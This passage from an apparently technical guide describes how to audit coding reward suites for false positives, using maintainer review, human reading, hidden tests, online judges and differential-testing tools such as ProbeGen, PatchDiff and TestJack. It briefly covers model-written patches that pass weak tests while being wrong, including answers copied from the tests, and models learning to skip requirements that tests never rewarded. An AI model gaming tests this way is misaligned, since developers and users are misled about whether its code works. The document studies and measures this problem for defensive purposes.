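If the description of the two patches is accurate, they produce the same sequence, and the "incorrect" patch is fine. Running both on a two-element set would have shown whether they do. One bad example suggests treating the 13% with some caution, though it doesn't overturn the other 31 verdicts.

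### "Would not merge" and "wrong"

A project's maintainers are best placed to judge a patch. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches by five models. The patches addressed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of 500 issues. Even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

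The adjustment is based on 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers, who didn't know this, accepted only 68% of them. METR divides every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model at 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a false-alarm rate of 32% and a sensitivity of 1, which assumes that the maintainers never accept a patch they should have rejected.

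That half still includes patches that are not false positives. Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch failed to fix the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Only the first two reasons make a patch a false positive. Verbose code that ignores the project's conventions is a good reason not to merge, but the program may still behave correctly. The distinction matters in practice because METR found that the main gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus came from patches that went from failing the tests to having only quality problems. METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller study of 18 tasks, had already found that agents often wrote functionally correct code that people could not use as is because of missing tests, formatting or general quality.

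The maintainers could also have missed real bugs. They had no automated tests or style checks to run, and METR told them the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made them more trusting. The share of patches that are wrong could therefore be higher than the rejection rate. An audit of a reward suite that uses maintainers should ask them separately whether the patch behaves correctly and whether they would merge it.

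### How often readers are wrong

The most detailed measurement of readers' errors comes from program repair. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) asked 35 professional developers to judge whether 189 patches from eight repair tools were correct, with five developers on each patch. All five gave the same verdict on 118 patches, or 62%. The average kappa between pairs of developers was 0.69, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. A majority of the five agreed on 187 patches, judging 152 incorrect and 35 correct.

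The developers of the repair tools had already labelled the same patches, and their labels matched the majority's 89% of the time. Most of the patches were plainly wrong, which made them easy to agree on. But of the 43 patches the developers had called correct, the majority judged 10 incorrect. That figure is more worrying for an audit of passing programs, because it concerns bugs that a reader missed.

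Le and colleagues then ran two automatic test generators, DiffTGen and Randoop, which look for inputs where a patch and the reference behave differently. DiffTGen exposed 27 patches and Randoop 31, for a total of 51 different patches. The developers had judged all 51 incorrect by majority, but they had rejected 152 patches in total, so they caught about three times as many as the tests did. The tests did expose one patch that the builders had called correct and three that they had left undecided.

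These numbers can also be used to check the recapture method. The two tools had 7 patches in common, which gives an estimated total of 27 × 31 / 7, or about 120 incorrect patches. The developers found 152. The estimate is too low, as expected, but it is also very imprecise because the overlap is only 7.

Majority judgments and published labels can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues report on a larger experiment in which random tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. On closer inspection, 10 of those labels were wrong and the other 6 flags were false alarms. About 4% of the "correct" labels were therefore wrong, and the true share may be higher because random tests can miss bugs.

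Some errors are slips. Le and colleagues wrote to 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority on a patch and asked them to look again, without saying why. Eight replied, and five of them changed their verdict to match the majority. Each developer had up to an hour to judge about 27 patches, or a little over two minutes per patch. Having the same person look again some days later takes little effort and can catch these mistakes.

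Other errors come from the reference solution. The developers in this study saw it beside each patch and judged whether the two were semantically equivalent. A reader who answers that question faithfully will reject a patch that solves the problem in a different but legitimate way, and accept one that repeats a bug in the reference. To limit this anchoring, readers can judge the program against the problem statement and write down a provisional verdict before seeing the reference.

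Readers agree more when they have a specific input to follow. In Chong, Ahmed and colleagues' *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), two doctoral students independently inspected model-written versions of 212 small changes to C projects, tracing each one with inputs that triggered the original bug or used the new feature. They agreed on every verdict. GPT-4o's code passed the project's tests on 124 changes in seven projects, but the students judged only 60 of its changes in those projects correct, so at least 64 of the 124 passes (52%) were wrong. Many of the original changes came without a new test, so code that left the bug unfixed could still pass. A reward suite normally includes a test that fails before the fix, so a smaller share of its passes should be wrong.

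Tired readers probably miss more bugs, although there is little evidence for this. METR's maintainers saw the same issues several times in successive waves, and their acceptance rate didn't change noticeably. That comparison was meant to detect a change in strictness, and a reader can stay equally strict while overlooking more bugs. Shuffling the programs at least spreads any such effect evenly across models and tasks.

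The largest obstacle is time. At ten minutes a reading, the 300 or so clean checks needed to show a rate below 1% would take two readers 50 hours each. Few teams will repeat that for every new version of a policy. Some audits therefore let models give the verdicts and have people check them, as Zhang and colleagues did for SWE-Gym. Le and colleagues suggest running test generators first, so that people only read the programs that pass the generated tests.

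## Running stronger or hidden tests on the programs that passed

A computer can run a program on hundreds of tests in the time a person needs to read its first few lines. An auditor can therefore put every passing program through a second, larger set of tests, not just a sample of 50, and count the new failures:

1. Run the reference solution on the extra tests and investigate any test that it fails.
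2. Rerun each passing program on the original suite and set aside those that now fail, since their results vary from run to run.
3. Run the rest on the extra tests, saving the input, the output and the type of each failure (wrong answer, crash or timeout).
4. Divide the number of programs with at least one new failure by the number that passed.

The result is an estimate of the share of passing programs that are wrong. Papers often report the fall in the pass rate instead, which has to be divided by the original pass rate to get this share. If a model passes 80% of tasks on the old tests and 68% on the old and new tests together, its pass rate has fallen by 12 percentage points, but 15% of the programs that passed the old tests have failed the new ones.

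EvalPlus, which Liu, Xia and colleagues released in 2023, made this method popular. It had about 80 times as many tests as the original HumanEval, and the same project produced the MBPP+ tests that Zhang later used. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the resulting drop in pass rate at 15%. Adding tests doesn't necessarily make a better check, and the later studies differ mainly in how they choose the inputs.

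### Making the extra inputs

EvalPlus starts from a few existing inputs and mutates them while keeping their types, so a list of integers stays a list of integers. AlphaCode's builders mutated inputs in a similar way for CodeContests. Mutation is automatic and takes little effort, but Wang and colleagues point out that it often breaks the rules that contest problems set for their inputs. Suppose a problem asks for an ordering of tasks, and the input "1→2, 2→3" means that task 1 comes before task 2 and task 2 before task 3. If a mutation subtracts 1 from the last number, "2→3" becomes "2→2", which requires task 2 to come before itself, so no correct answer exists.

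For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues had a language model read each problem statement, list the constraints and likely mistakes, and write a program that generates inputs. This generator has about 20 commands for inputs of different sizes and shapes. Another model writes a validator, a program that checks each input against the constraints and reports violations so that the first model can fix its generator. Running every command once gives an average of 25 tests per problem, and running each with five random seeds gives 98. The system also runs the validator on the sample inputs from the statement, and a validator that rejects any of them is too strict. But if the validator omits a constraint, the samples will still pass, and some invalid inputs will get through.

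*HARDTESTGEN* combines several kinds of test input. A model writes 10 small inputs directly, and a random generator runs 20 times. When the possible answers fall into categories such as "Yes" and "No", the model instead writes a separate generator for each category, because random inputs might nearly all have the same answer. The model also describes flawed programs that somebody might write, and writes generators for inputs that should break them.

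These targeted inputs matter most for slow programs. For example, a naive program might compute the total distance from every node of a tree to its root by walking up from each node separately. In a random tree with 100,000 nodes, a typical node might be a dozen steps from the root, so the program takes about a million steps and finishes easily. On a single chain of the same size, it takes about 5 billion steps.

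Tests can also be based on real mistakes. Ma and colleagues pair a contestant's failed submission with the same person's corrected version, and a model looks for inputs on which the two behave differently. Ye, Liu and colleagues, in *Themis*, ask models of different sizes to write wrong solutions in the style of programmers at different skill levels. They use these solutions to pick a small set of tests, since running a full suite on every rollout would slow training down. Their full suites caught 93% of wrong solutions, but these solutions came from the same kind of prompting, so the figure may not hold for other bugs.

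Simply adding more random inputs soon stops helping. On AtCoder problems, Ma and colleagues found that 100 random tests caught 83% of the wrong human submissions, while 50 of their targeted tests caught 94%. They model this with the same design effect that applies to programs from one task. If an average test catches a given wrong program with probability *p*, and the results of different tests have an average correlation *r*, then *n* tests catch roughly

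1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*))

of the wrong programs. With *p* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.1, 50 tests catch 85% and 1,000 tests catch only 89%. The correlation in this formula mostly stands for differences between bugs. Random inputs expose some bugs almost immediately and others practically never, and a thousand more random inputs do little about the second kind.

### Getting the expected outputs

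A test needs an expected output as well as an input. The auditor usually gets that output by running the reference solution, as Ye and colleagues do. If the reference has a bug, a correct program will fail any test where the reference's output is wrong.

*HARDTESTGEN* reduces this risk by running up to eight human-written solutions per problem. If two of them give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, it accepts their shared outputs as the expected ones. Two people can still make the same mistake, but this is less likely than one person making it. A strict agreement rule that discards inputs on which accepted solutions disagree can lose some of the best tests, because these may be the difficult inputs that expose a bug in one of the solutions.

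The output comparison can also reject correct programs. If task 1 must come before tasks 2 and 3, both "1 2 3" and "1 3 2" are valid orderings, but a plain text comparison accepts only the one that the reference program printed. In the *HARDTESTGEN* dataset, 25.4% of the problems needed a special function to decide whether two outputs were equivalent. A language model wrote these functions, so an audit should also test them on pairs of outputs known to be equivalent.

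### Why the count can be too low or too high

Extra tests miss a bug if none of their inputs trigger it. The leap-year program that only checks divisibility by 4 passed tests for 2024, 2023 and 2000. Mutating those years by one in either direction adds 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2025. The program gets all four right, so an audit with these tests would count it as correct.

The opposite error happens when a test is unfair. Suppose the statement promises that the year is a positive integer, and a program answers correctly for all of them but refuses anything else:

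```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year < 1:
        raise ValueError("year must be positive")
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

assert is_leap(0) == True    # a generated test
```

The reference solution has no such check and returns True for year 0, so the generated test expects True. The program raises an error and is counted as wrong, although it meets every requirement in the problem statement. A validator would have removed this test.

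Timeouts cause the same kind of false alarm. A correct program that takes 0.8 seconds on an idle machine may take 1.2 seconds when 64 programs share the machine, and so fail a one-second limit. Rerunning each program that timed out, alone and with a longer limit, separates these cases from programs whose algorithm is too slow.

Missed bugs and false alarms can cancel out in the estimate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passing programs are wrong. The extra tests catch 60 of them, but also fail 40 of the 900 correct programs because of invalid inputs, strict comparisons and timeouts. The audit therefore flags 100 programs, giving an estimate of 10%. This matches the true rate, even though 40 of the flagged programs are correct and 40 wrong programs were missed. If the auditor then fixes the unfair tests, the estimate falls to 6%, which is less accurate because false alarms no longer offset the missed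 bugs.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can adjust the estimate for both errors if the auditor knows how often the stronger tests flag correct programs and how often they miss wrong ones. False alarms can be a large share of the flagged programs, and in Zhang's review of MBPP+, only about half of those flagged were wrong.

### Filtering tests with known-correct programs

Contest problems come with many accepted solutions, which an auditor can use to find unfair tests. If a generated test rejects a large share of these solutions, the test is probably wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (July 2026) drops generated tests that reject too many known-correct programs.

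Dropping every test that rejects even one "known-correct" program would discard useful tests, because some of those programs are false positives that the original judge missed. Suppose a problem has 50 accepted solutions, 2 of which contain a bug that nobody has noticed. A new test that exposes this bug rejects 4% of the accepted solutions, while a test with an invalid input might reject 30%. A cut-off at 10% keeps the first test and removes the second.

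A tolerant cut-off still lets through a test that unfairly rejects a few correct programs, such as those that print an unusual but valid answer. The generated tests in the code-optimization study rejected some accepted solutions on about half of the problems, and you can't tell from that count how many of the rejections were justified. Someone has to inspect the failing inputs. It makes sense to start with the tests that reject only one or two accepted programs, because these are either the most valuable tests or the most subtly broken.

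### What a rejection rate on labelled submissions measures

Many researchers judge their extra tests by running them on old contest submissions whose verdicts are already known. Wang and colleagues used 1.72 million such submissions for CodeContests+. In the same kind of evaluation, the tests in *CodeContests-O* rejected 89.35% of incorrect submissions. The 10.65% that passed is the false-positive rate on labelled submissions, which is different from the fraction of a model's passing programs that are wrong.

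The 89% also doesn't measure how many of the wrong programs that pass the reward suite these tests would catch. Suppose a problem set has 1,000 submissions labelled wrong. The reward suite rejects 800 of them, and the extra tests reject the same 800 plus 100 more. The extra tests' published rejection rate would be 90%, but they catch only half of the 200 wrong programs that pass the reward suite. An auditor who finds that the extra tests flag 10% of a model's passes, with no false alarms, should therefore estimate that about 20% of the passes are wrong. Using the published 90% would give 11%.

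Labelled human submissions can be used to estimate the share of passing programs that are wrong, if the auditor first removes those that fail the reward suite. The remaining errors are still human ones, however. Ma and colleagues found that wrong programs written by models tend to fail in similar ways, while human mistakes vary much more. They also found that suites built mostly from model-generated data missed human bugs more often than model bugs. Figures from human submissions may therefore overstate the rate for a policy's programs, though the kinds of errors the policy makes can change during training.

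An average can also hide very uneven coverage. On 270 recent contest problems with about 41 wrong submissions each, the method of Ma and colleagues caught 90.6% of the wrong submissions using up to 50 tests per problem. The tests caught every known wrong submission on 32.6% of the problems. If misses were spread evenly, a suite with the same average would catch them all on only about 2% of the problems. The misses must therefore be concentrated on certain problems, which a policy would encounter repeatedly in training.

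### Stronger tests for repository patches

A repository task usually has just one known-correct patch and no archive of labelled submissions, so *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write patches as well as tests. It applies this method to all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

A model writes more tests based on the issue, the gold patch and the existing tests. It then looks for tests that depend on details of the gold patch, such as the wording of an error message, and loosens them. Program analysis identifies the lines that the patch affects, and the model writes tests for any that the tests still don't run.

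Next, a model writes variants of the gold patch that still pass the original tests. In one task, a file reader must recognise the marker "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. The gold patch converts the marker to upper case before comparing, while one variant accepts only "NO" and "no". The original tests don't include "No", so the variant passes. Three models vote on whether each variant is equivalent to the gold patch. Wrong variants that pass the new tests show where more tests are needed, and equivalent variants that fail show which tests are too strict. On a sample of 100 variants, the models' labels matched human labels 98% of the time.

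The extra tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches by the top 30 agents on the leaderboard, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. UTBoost, an earlier tool by some of the same researchers, had rejected only 105 of the same patches, or about 1%, which was probably a large underestimate of the share of passing patches that were wrong.

The 19.8% figure depends partly on tests that needed correction. When Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand, they found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks still required something specific to the gold patch. For example, one issue reported that the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display a value made of raw bytes. The gold patch shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, and a generated test checked for this limit, although it isn't in the issue. Yu and colleagues corrected the tests for all 53 tasks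 before computing the 19.8%. Without those tasks, 1,683 patches fail, or 15.2% of the original total, so nearly a quarter of the rejections come from those 53 tasks.

Whether other rejections are justified depends on what counts as wrong. In one Django issue, developers had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The gold patch converts the password to a string first, but 25 of the agents' patches don't, so they work for ordinary passwords and fail if the password is configured as a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, but an auditor who judges only by the issue's stated requirements might call them undetermined. The group also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes. It had no category for correct patches that a test had rejected unfairly, so we can't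 estimate the false-alarm rate from these counts.

The results also depend on which model writes the tests. Tests written by GPT-5 and by GLM-4.7, an open model, each rejected at least one patch on 31 of 50 randomly chosen tasks, but the average score fell by 19.4 points with GPT-5's tests and by 15.9 with GLM-4.7's.

The published scores also make it possible to compare models that used the same minimal, bash-only agent setup. The last two columns below treat every rejected patch as wrong and every surviving patch as correct:

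| Model | Passes original tests | Also passes extra tests | Wrong share of passes | False-positive rate of original tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5 nano | 34.8% | 22.8% | 34% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% | 3% |

From the weakest model to the strongest, the share of passing patches that are wrong changes fairly little, while the false-positive rate rises more than tenfold. This matches what Iyengar found on HumanEval. When a strong model fails to solve an issue, its patch is often close enough to pass the original tests, so a suite with a low false-positive rate on a weak model may have a high one on the policy to be trained.

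### Sending programs to the original online judge

The best hidden tests for a contest program are usually the ones its problem-setters wrote. Sites such as LeetCode, Codeforces and AtCoder run these tests on submitted programs. The tests target known mistakes, enforce the real time limits, and are independent of the model or reference solution used to build the reward suite. An auditor can submit the programs that passed the reward suite and count how many the site rejects.

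*HARDTESTGEN* used such verdicts to check its own tests. For programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, the share of passing programs that were wrong was about 11 percentage points lower on average than with existing tests, and up to 40 points lower on harder problems.

Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, and submitted them to LeetCode. LeetCode rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. Ma and colleagues give no sample size, so these percentages could be quite imprecise.

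The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found a much lower rate on a different kind of task. It inserts one to four single-line bugs into correct programs and asks models to repair them. The researchers took 216 repaired programs from the LiveCodeBench portion, 24 from each of nine models, that passed the tests but differed from the original correct version. LeetCode accepted 212 and rejected 4, or 1.85%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.7% to 4.7%. The sample excluded programs identical to the original, and including them would lower the rate.

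In the same study, expert readers examined 100 passing repairs and found none wrong. This is consistent with the judge's result, because if 1.85% of passing repairs were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no wrong ones about 15% of the time.

The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* suggests that its rate is low because a model repairing a program starts from code that is almost right. The rejected repairs also tended to contain more unnecessary rewriting, but there were only four, so this is weak evidence. The explanation is plausible, so the 1.85% shouldn't be used for a policy that writes programs from scratch, even on the same problems with the same tests.

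The study contrasts its 1.85% with a 6.5% false-positive rate for LiveCodeBench in a sample of 101 examples, citing Ma and colleagues. The 6.5% can't be a share of 101 programs, since six out of 101 is 5.9% and seven is 6.9%. Ma and colleagues used 101 AtCoder problems to compare LiveCodeBench's tests with their own suite, CodeCompass. LiveCodeBench's tests caught 78.85% of the wrong human submissions and CodeCompass caught 93.44%. The 6.5% probably comes from the 6.56% that CodeCompass missed.

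If so, the number is for the wrong suite. The corresponding figure for LiveCodeBench is 21%. Neither figure is comparable with the 1.85%, because both are shares of wrong human submissions, while the 1.85% is a share of passing repairs. LeetCode's rejection rates of 20% and 40% are a better comparison, although their sample size is missing.

Resubmission only works for problems that still have a working judge that accepts the program's language and input format. MBPP exercises, HumanEval exercises and repository patches have no official judge. Submitting programs is also slow, so *HARDTESTGEN* rules it out as a training reward, though an audit of a few hundred programs is manageable. For older AtCoder problems, an auditor can run the official tests locally, but Ma and colleagues note that AtCoder stopped publishing tests for new contests in December 2024.

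Official judges make mistakes too. Wang and colleagues mention that even the 2007 ICPC World Finals had an incorrect test, in Problem J. Missed bugs seem to be more common than faulty tests. At least 4.4% of the accepted submissions in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* were wrong. An accepted program has passed a demanding test that the policy never trained against, but because judges miss some bugs, a false-positive rate based on their rejections is still likely to be somewhat too low. Wrong answers and timeouts belong in separate counts, and the judge's message shows which of them caused a rejection.

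## Comparing a passing program's behaviour with a reference solution

MBPP exercises and repository tasks have no official judge, but most of them come with a reference solution. An auditor can run a passing program and the reference on the same new inputs and look for different results. Software engineers call this differential testing. According to *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026), it has worked well on compilers and database systems, which often lack a usable formal specification. For the leap-year function, it takes one line:

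```python
def passing(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

def reference(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

[y for y in range(1, 2001) if passing(y) != reference(y)]
# [100, 200, 300, 500, ..., 1800, 1900]
```

The programs disagree on 15 of the 2,000 years, and nobody had to know beforehand whether 1900 was a leap year. Not having to write expected outputs avoids a common source of faulty tests. In an example from *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026), a model wrote a test for a function that adds up the character codes of the upper-case letters in a string. The test's expected output for "woArBld" was 213, which counts an upper-case R that isn't in the string. The reference returns 131, the correct sum for A and B.

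A differential tester can read the program first and look for inputs that it might handle incorrectly, whereas a fixed test suite is written without seeing the program.

### When a difference is not an error

The auditor has to decide what counts as a different result. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) compares two versions of a code base and counts a difference if only one version raises an error, if both raise errors of different types, or if both finish with different outputs. It removes timestamps from the outputs, reruns every test on both versions, and drops any test whose result changes on either version. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) treats all errors as the same and ignores tiny differences between decimal numbers. A program that raises a `ValueError` where the reference raises a `TypeError` therefore differs under the first definition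 but not the second.

Even a clear difference may not mean the program is wrong. The input may break a rule missing from the problem statement, or the task may allow several correct outputs. Some generated tests are unfair for the same reasons.

It is sometimes debatable whether a difference in behaviour counts as an error. Allamanis and Yin describe two programs that count occurrences of a word regardless of case. One converts the whole text to lower case at once, and the other converts it letter by letter. Their results differ for Greek, where a sigma at the end of a word has its own lower-case form. The difference hardly matters in a student exercise, but it could matter in software used in Greece.

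A bug in the reference solution can make the comparison's result incorrect, just as it can make expected outputs incorrect. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) lists this risk among its limitations.

### ProbeGen: searching for a difference between two functions

Allamanis and Yin's tool, ProbeGen, gives a language model the source code of both programs. The model writes a short script that generates inputs, and the tool runs both programs on them and returns the outputs to the model before its next attempt. The search starts with three scripts, follows each with two more, and continues each of those for two further rounds, so it makes at most 21 model calls per program. When the outputs differ, the tool gives a model the problem statement, the input and both outputs, and prompts it to judge whether the difference matters.

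Allamanis and Yin ran this comparison on about 10,000 programs written for LBPP, a set of Python problems. Of the programs that passed the unit tests, 24.3% differed from the reference in a way that the filter classified as important. They reviewed a sample of these differences by hand and found that 77.1% were real, which lowers the estimate to 18.7% of passing programs.

The filter has a large effect. Without it, 43% of the passing programs would have counted as different. Random inputs restricted only by the code's type annotations gave 72% on the programs where that method could run, and many of those differences were spurious. A longer search tends to find more harmless differences along with the real ones, because ProbeGen usually needed several rounds before it tried inputs that broke unstated rules, such as a negative number of students.

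The 18.7% estimate accounts for false alarms but not for missed bugs. ProbeGen flagged 89% of the programs that failed the unit tests, which gives a rough idea of how many wrong programs it misses. In about four in ten of the rest, it had found a difference but the filter dismissed it. Wrong programs that pass the unit tests are probably harder to catch, so the true share of wrong programs among those that passed could well be above 18.7%.

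We can infer little about any particular policy from that share, though. Allamanis and Yin wanted a wide variety of mistakes, so they prompted the models to write as, for example, a "careless" data analyst or an "incompetent" teacher.

### PatchDiff: comparing patches to a repository

Differential testing is harder on a repository, because a patch may change an internal function that users never call directly. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, built a tool called PatchDiff for this case. It runs the project's tests and records which functions lead to the changed code. It then picks up to ten functions that the developers' tests call directly, preferring those closest to the change. For each function, GPT-4o mini reads both patches and writes tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20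 times with each patch and keeps only the tests that pass every time with one patch and fail at least once with the other.

Three coding agents had produced 877 passing patches for SWE-bench Verified. PatchDiff found a difference from the gold patch in 260 of them, or 29.6%. Wang, Pradel and Liu reviewed 77 of the 260 by hand:

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
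| Undetermined | 51 | 66.2% |

Half of the wrong patches fixed the reported issue but broke something else. In one task, the mathematics library SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation off. The gold patch corrected the faulty check. An agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

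The undetermined patches mostly differ from the gold patches in details that the issue leaves open. For example, one Matplotlib issue describes a figure that Python couldn't save to a file because of an attached drawing object. An agent's patch removes that object when the figure is saved and leaves it empty when the figure is loaded, while the gold patch keeps it available. Neither the issue nor a closer reading of the code shows which behaviour the developers want.

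If 28.6% of all 260 differing patches are wrong, that is about 74 patches. Wang, Pradel and Liu add 23 that showed no difference under PatchDiff but failed when run against all of the project's test files (SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix modified). Together these are about 11% of the 877 passing patches, or about 31% if every undetermined patch is also wrong.

PatchDiff had flagged only 45 (66%) of the 68 wrong patches that running all the test files exposed. Existing tests could already catch these bugs, so PatchDiff's sensitivity to other bugs may be different. But when it finds no difference, that doesn't prove that a patch is correct or equivalent to the reference patch.

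Finding no difference means very little if the tests reach only a tenth of a patch, so it helps to know how much of the changed code they ran. Hu and colleagues measure the share of changed lines that their tests reach, counting lines in both versions, and give the model this information before it writes more tests. On 463 pull requests, the tests reached 90.7% of those lines on average and found a difference in 78.2% of the pull requests.

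### TestJack: starting from the task statement

Since so many of PatchDiff's differences turned out to be undetermined, it makes sense to look only for differences that the task statement cares about. *TestJack* does this with two agents, both based on language models. For each passing attempt at a task:

1. The first agent sets up three copies of the repository, one with the attempt's patch, one with the reference patch and one with neither.
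2. It splits the task statement into separate requirements and notes which of them the original tests cover.
3. It looks for likely faults in the patch, such as code that the original tests never run or answers copied from the tests.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must pass on the reference and fail on the patch.
5. A second agent reviews each test using the task statement as the only authority, and rejects tests that demand something the statement doesn't. It may not use the reference to work out what the task requires.
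6. The attempt counts as wrong if it fails at least one test that the reviewer accepts.

Steps 4 and 5 guard against different errors. Running a test on the reference catches most wrong expected results, and the reviewer should notice a test that checks an arbitrary choice in the reference.

One task was to make Navidrome, a music server, store the paths of all image files for each album in a new database column. The only new check in the original tests was whether the program found an image file while scanning a folder, so an attempt that never created the column passed. The added test sets up a temporary database in the usual way and looks for the column, which exists with the reference patch but not with the attempt's.

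The audit rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts, or 34.4%, though the rate varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |

DeepSWE accounts for four in five rejections, and without it the overall rate would be 18.6%. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from only two tasks.

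#### Sharing tests between attempts

Each of these audits is resource-intensive, so TestJack also has a version that does fewer of them. It first writes some tests from the task statement, the original tests and the reference, and removes the attempts that fail them. It then picks one of the remaining attempts at random, audits it in full, and runs any confirmed tests on all the others. It does this up to three times per task.

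On a task about storing web cookies, 42 attempts passed the original tests. The first set of new tests rejected 11 of them, and the tests from three full audits rejected another 13. One of those audits found a patch that sent "secure" cookies over encrypted WebSocket connections, although the task allowed them only over HTTPS. The agent probably would not have thought to test for this without seeing the patch.

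The cheaper version cut the cost by 84.6% on three benchmarks and caught 72.4% of the attempts that the full audit rejected, but it also rejected many that the full audit cleared. Of 2,931 passing attempts, the full audit rejected 43% and the cheaper version rejected 64%. Only 31% failed both, and 75% failed at least one.

This disagreement also casts doubt on the 34.4%, because whether a test is fair doesn't depend on which attempt led to it. If the shared tests are fair, the full audit missed hundreds of wrong programs. If many of them are unfair, the reviewer agent accepts unfair tests, and some of the full audit's rejections are probably mistaken too. *TestJack* attributes the disagreement mostly to unclear task statements, which suggests that many of the shared tests are unfair.

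#### What TestJack measures badly

No human checked a sample of the verdicts, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The published precision and recall only compare other methods with the full audit. Readers could estimate the rate by judging a random sample of rejected attempts and another of cleared ones, as in the two-stage estimate. Until then, the 43.5% for DeepSWE is hard to compare with the 0.9% that Rajan confirmed there.

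Unclear task statements are the hardest part of this comparison. One DeepSWE task asked for a flag called `is_following_end` on a scrolling text window. The statement doesn't say whether the flag should be true when the window is at the end but automatic scrolling is off. The reference returns False, and all 30 attempts returned True. TestJack attributes such failures to the statement instead of the attempts if the statement doesn't mention the requirement and more than half of the models usually fail its test. By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have an unclear statement.

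The rule is reasonable for a benchmark but risky for a reward suite. *TestJack* itself points out that models may ignore an obvious requirement because tests in training never rewarded it. The rule would then excuse the kind of error that a weak reward suite teaches. It also keeps an unfair test in use if only a minority of models fail it.

Requiring the reference to pass every test also has a drawback. If the reference omits something the statement asks for, step 4 discards every test of that requirement, and a patch with the same omission goes undetected.

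### When there is no reference

Some tasks have tests but no trusted solution. An auditor can still compare the passing programs with one another. If two of them give different outputs for an input that has only one correct output, at least one of them is wrong.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a lower bound. For a given task, let *E* be the probability that a randomly drawn program gives the wrong output on a randomly drawn input. Let *I*, the "incoherence", be the probability that two independently drawn programs give different outputs on the same input. Two programs can differ only if at least one is wrong, and the probability of that is at most *E* + *E*. So

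*I* ≤ 2*E*, and therefore *E* ≥ *I*/2

Suppose 70% of the programs answer "yes" on some input and 30% answer "no". Two random programs then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so at least 21% of the answers are wrong. Counting the answers gives a tighter bound. Only one answer can be right, so at least 30% of the programs are wrong, or 70% if the right answer is "no".

For an audit, it is usually better to compare whole programs than single answers. Suppose half of the passing leap-year programs have the century bug and half are correct. On a random year, two randomly chosen programs disagree only 0.4% of the time, which gives a lower bound of 0.2% on the share of wrong answers. But half of all pairs disagree on some year, so at least a quarter of the programs must be wrong.

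Valentin and colleagues tested the measure on 16 models, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. They kept every program, including those that would fail the original tests. Among tasks where some program gave a wrong output, the programs' outputs differed on 69% of MBPP tasks and 66% of HumanEval tasks. On MBPP the average incoherence was 12%, which guarantees an error of at least 6%, while the actual error was 30%. With GPT-4o on MBPP, going from 10 to 50 programs per task raised the detection rate only from 72% to 81%.

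The bound is so far below the true error because models often make the same mistake every time. Where all ten programs agreed, they were wrong on 19% of MBPP inputs on average. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that models settled on a single wrong reading of the task for 3% of HumanEval tasks, 11% of MBPP tasks and 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests require the largest whole number. The task statement supports either reading.

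Passing programs probably make even more similar mistakes, because the tests have already removed the programs that behave most differently. Using programs from other models can help, but only partly. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Programs from different models failed less similarly than programs from the same model, but still failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Knight and Leveson had found the same thing decades earlier with separate teams of human programmers.

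Adding programs from other models makes the lower bound apply to the whole mixture, not just to the policy's programs. Individual disagreements are still useful because each gives a reader a specific input on which to check the policy's program against the task statement.

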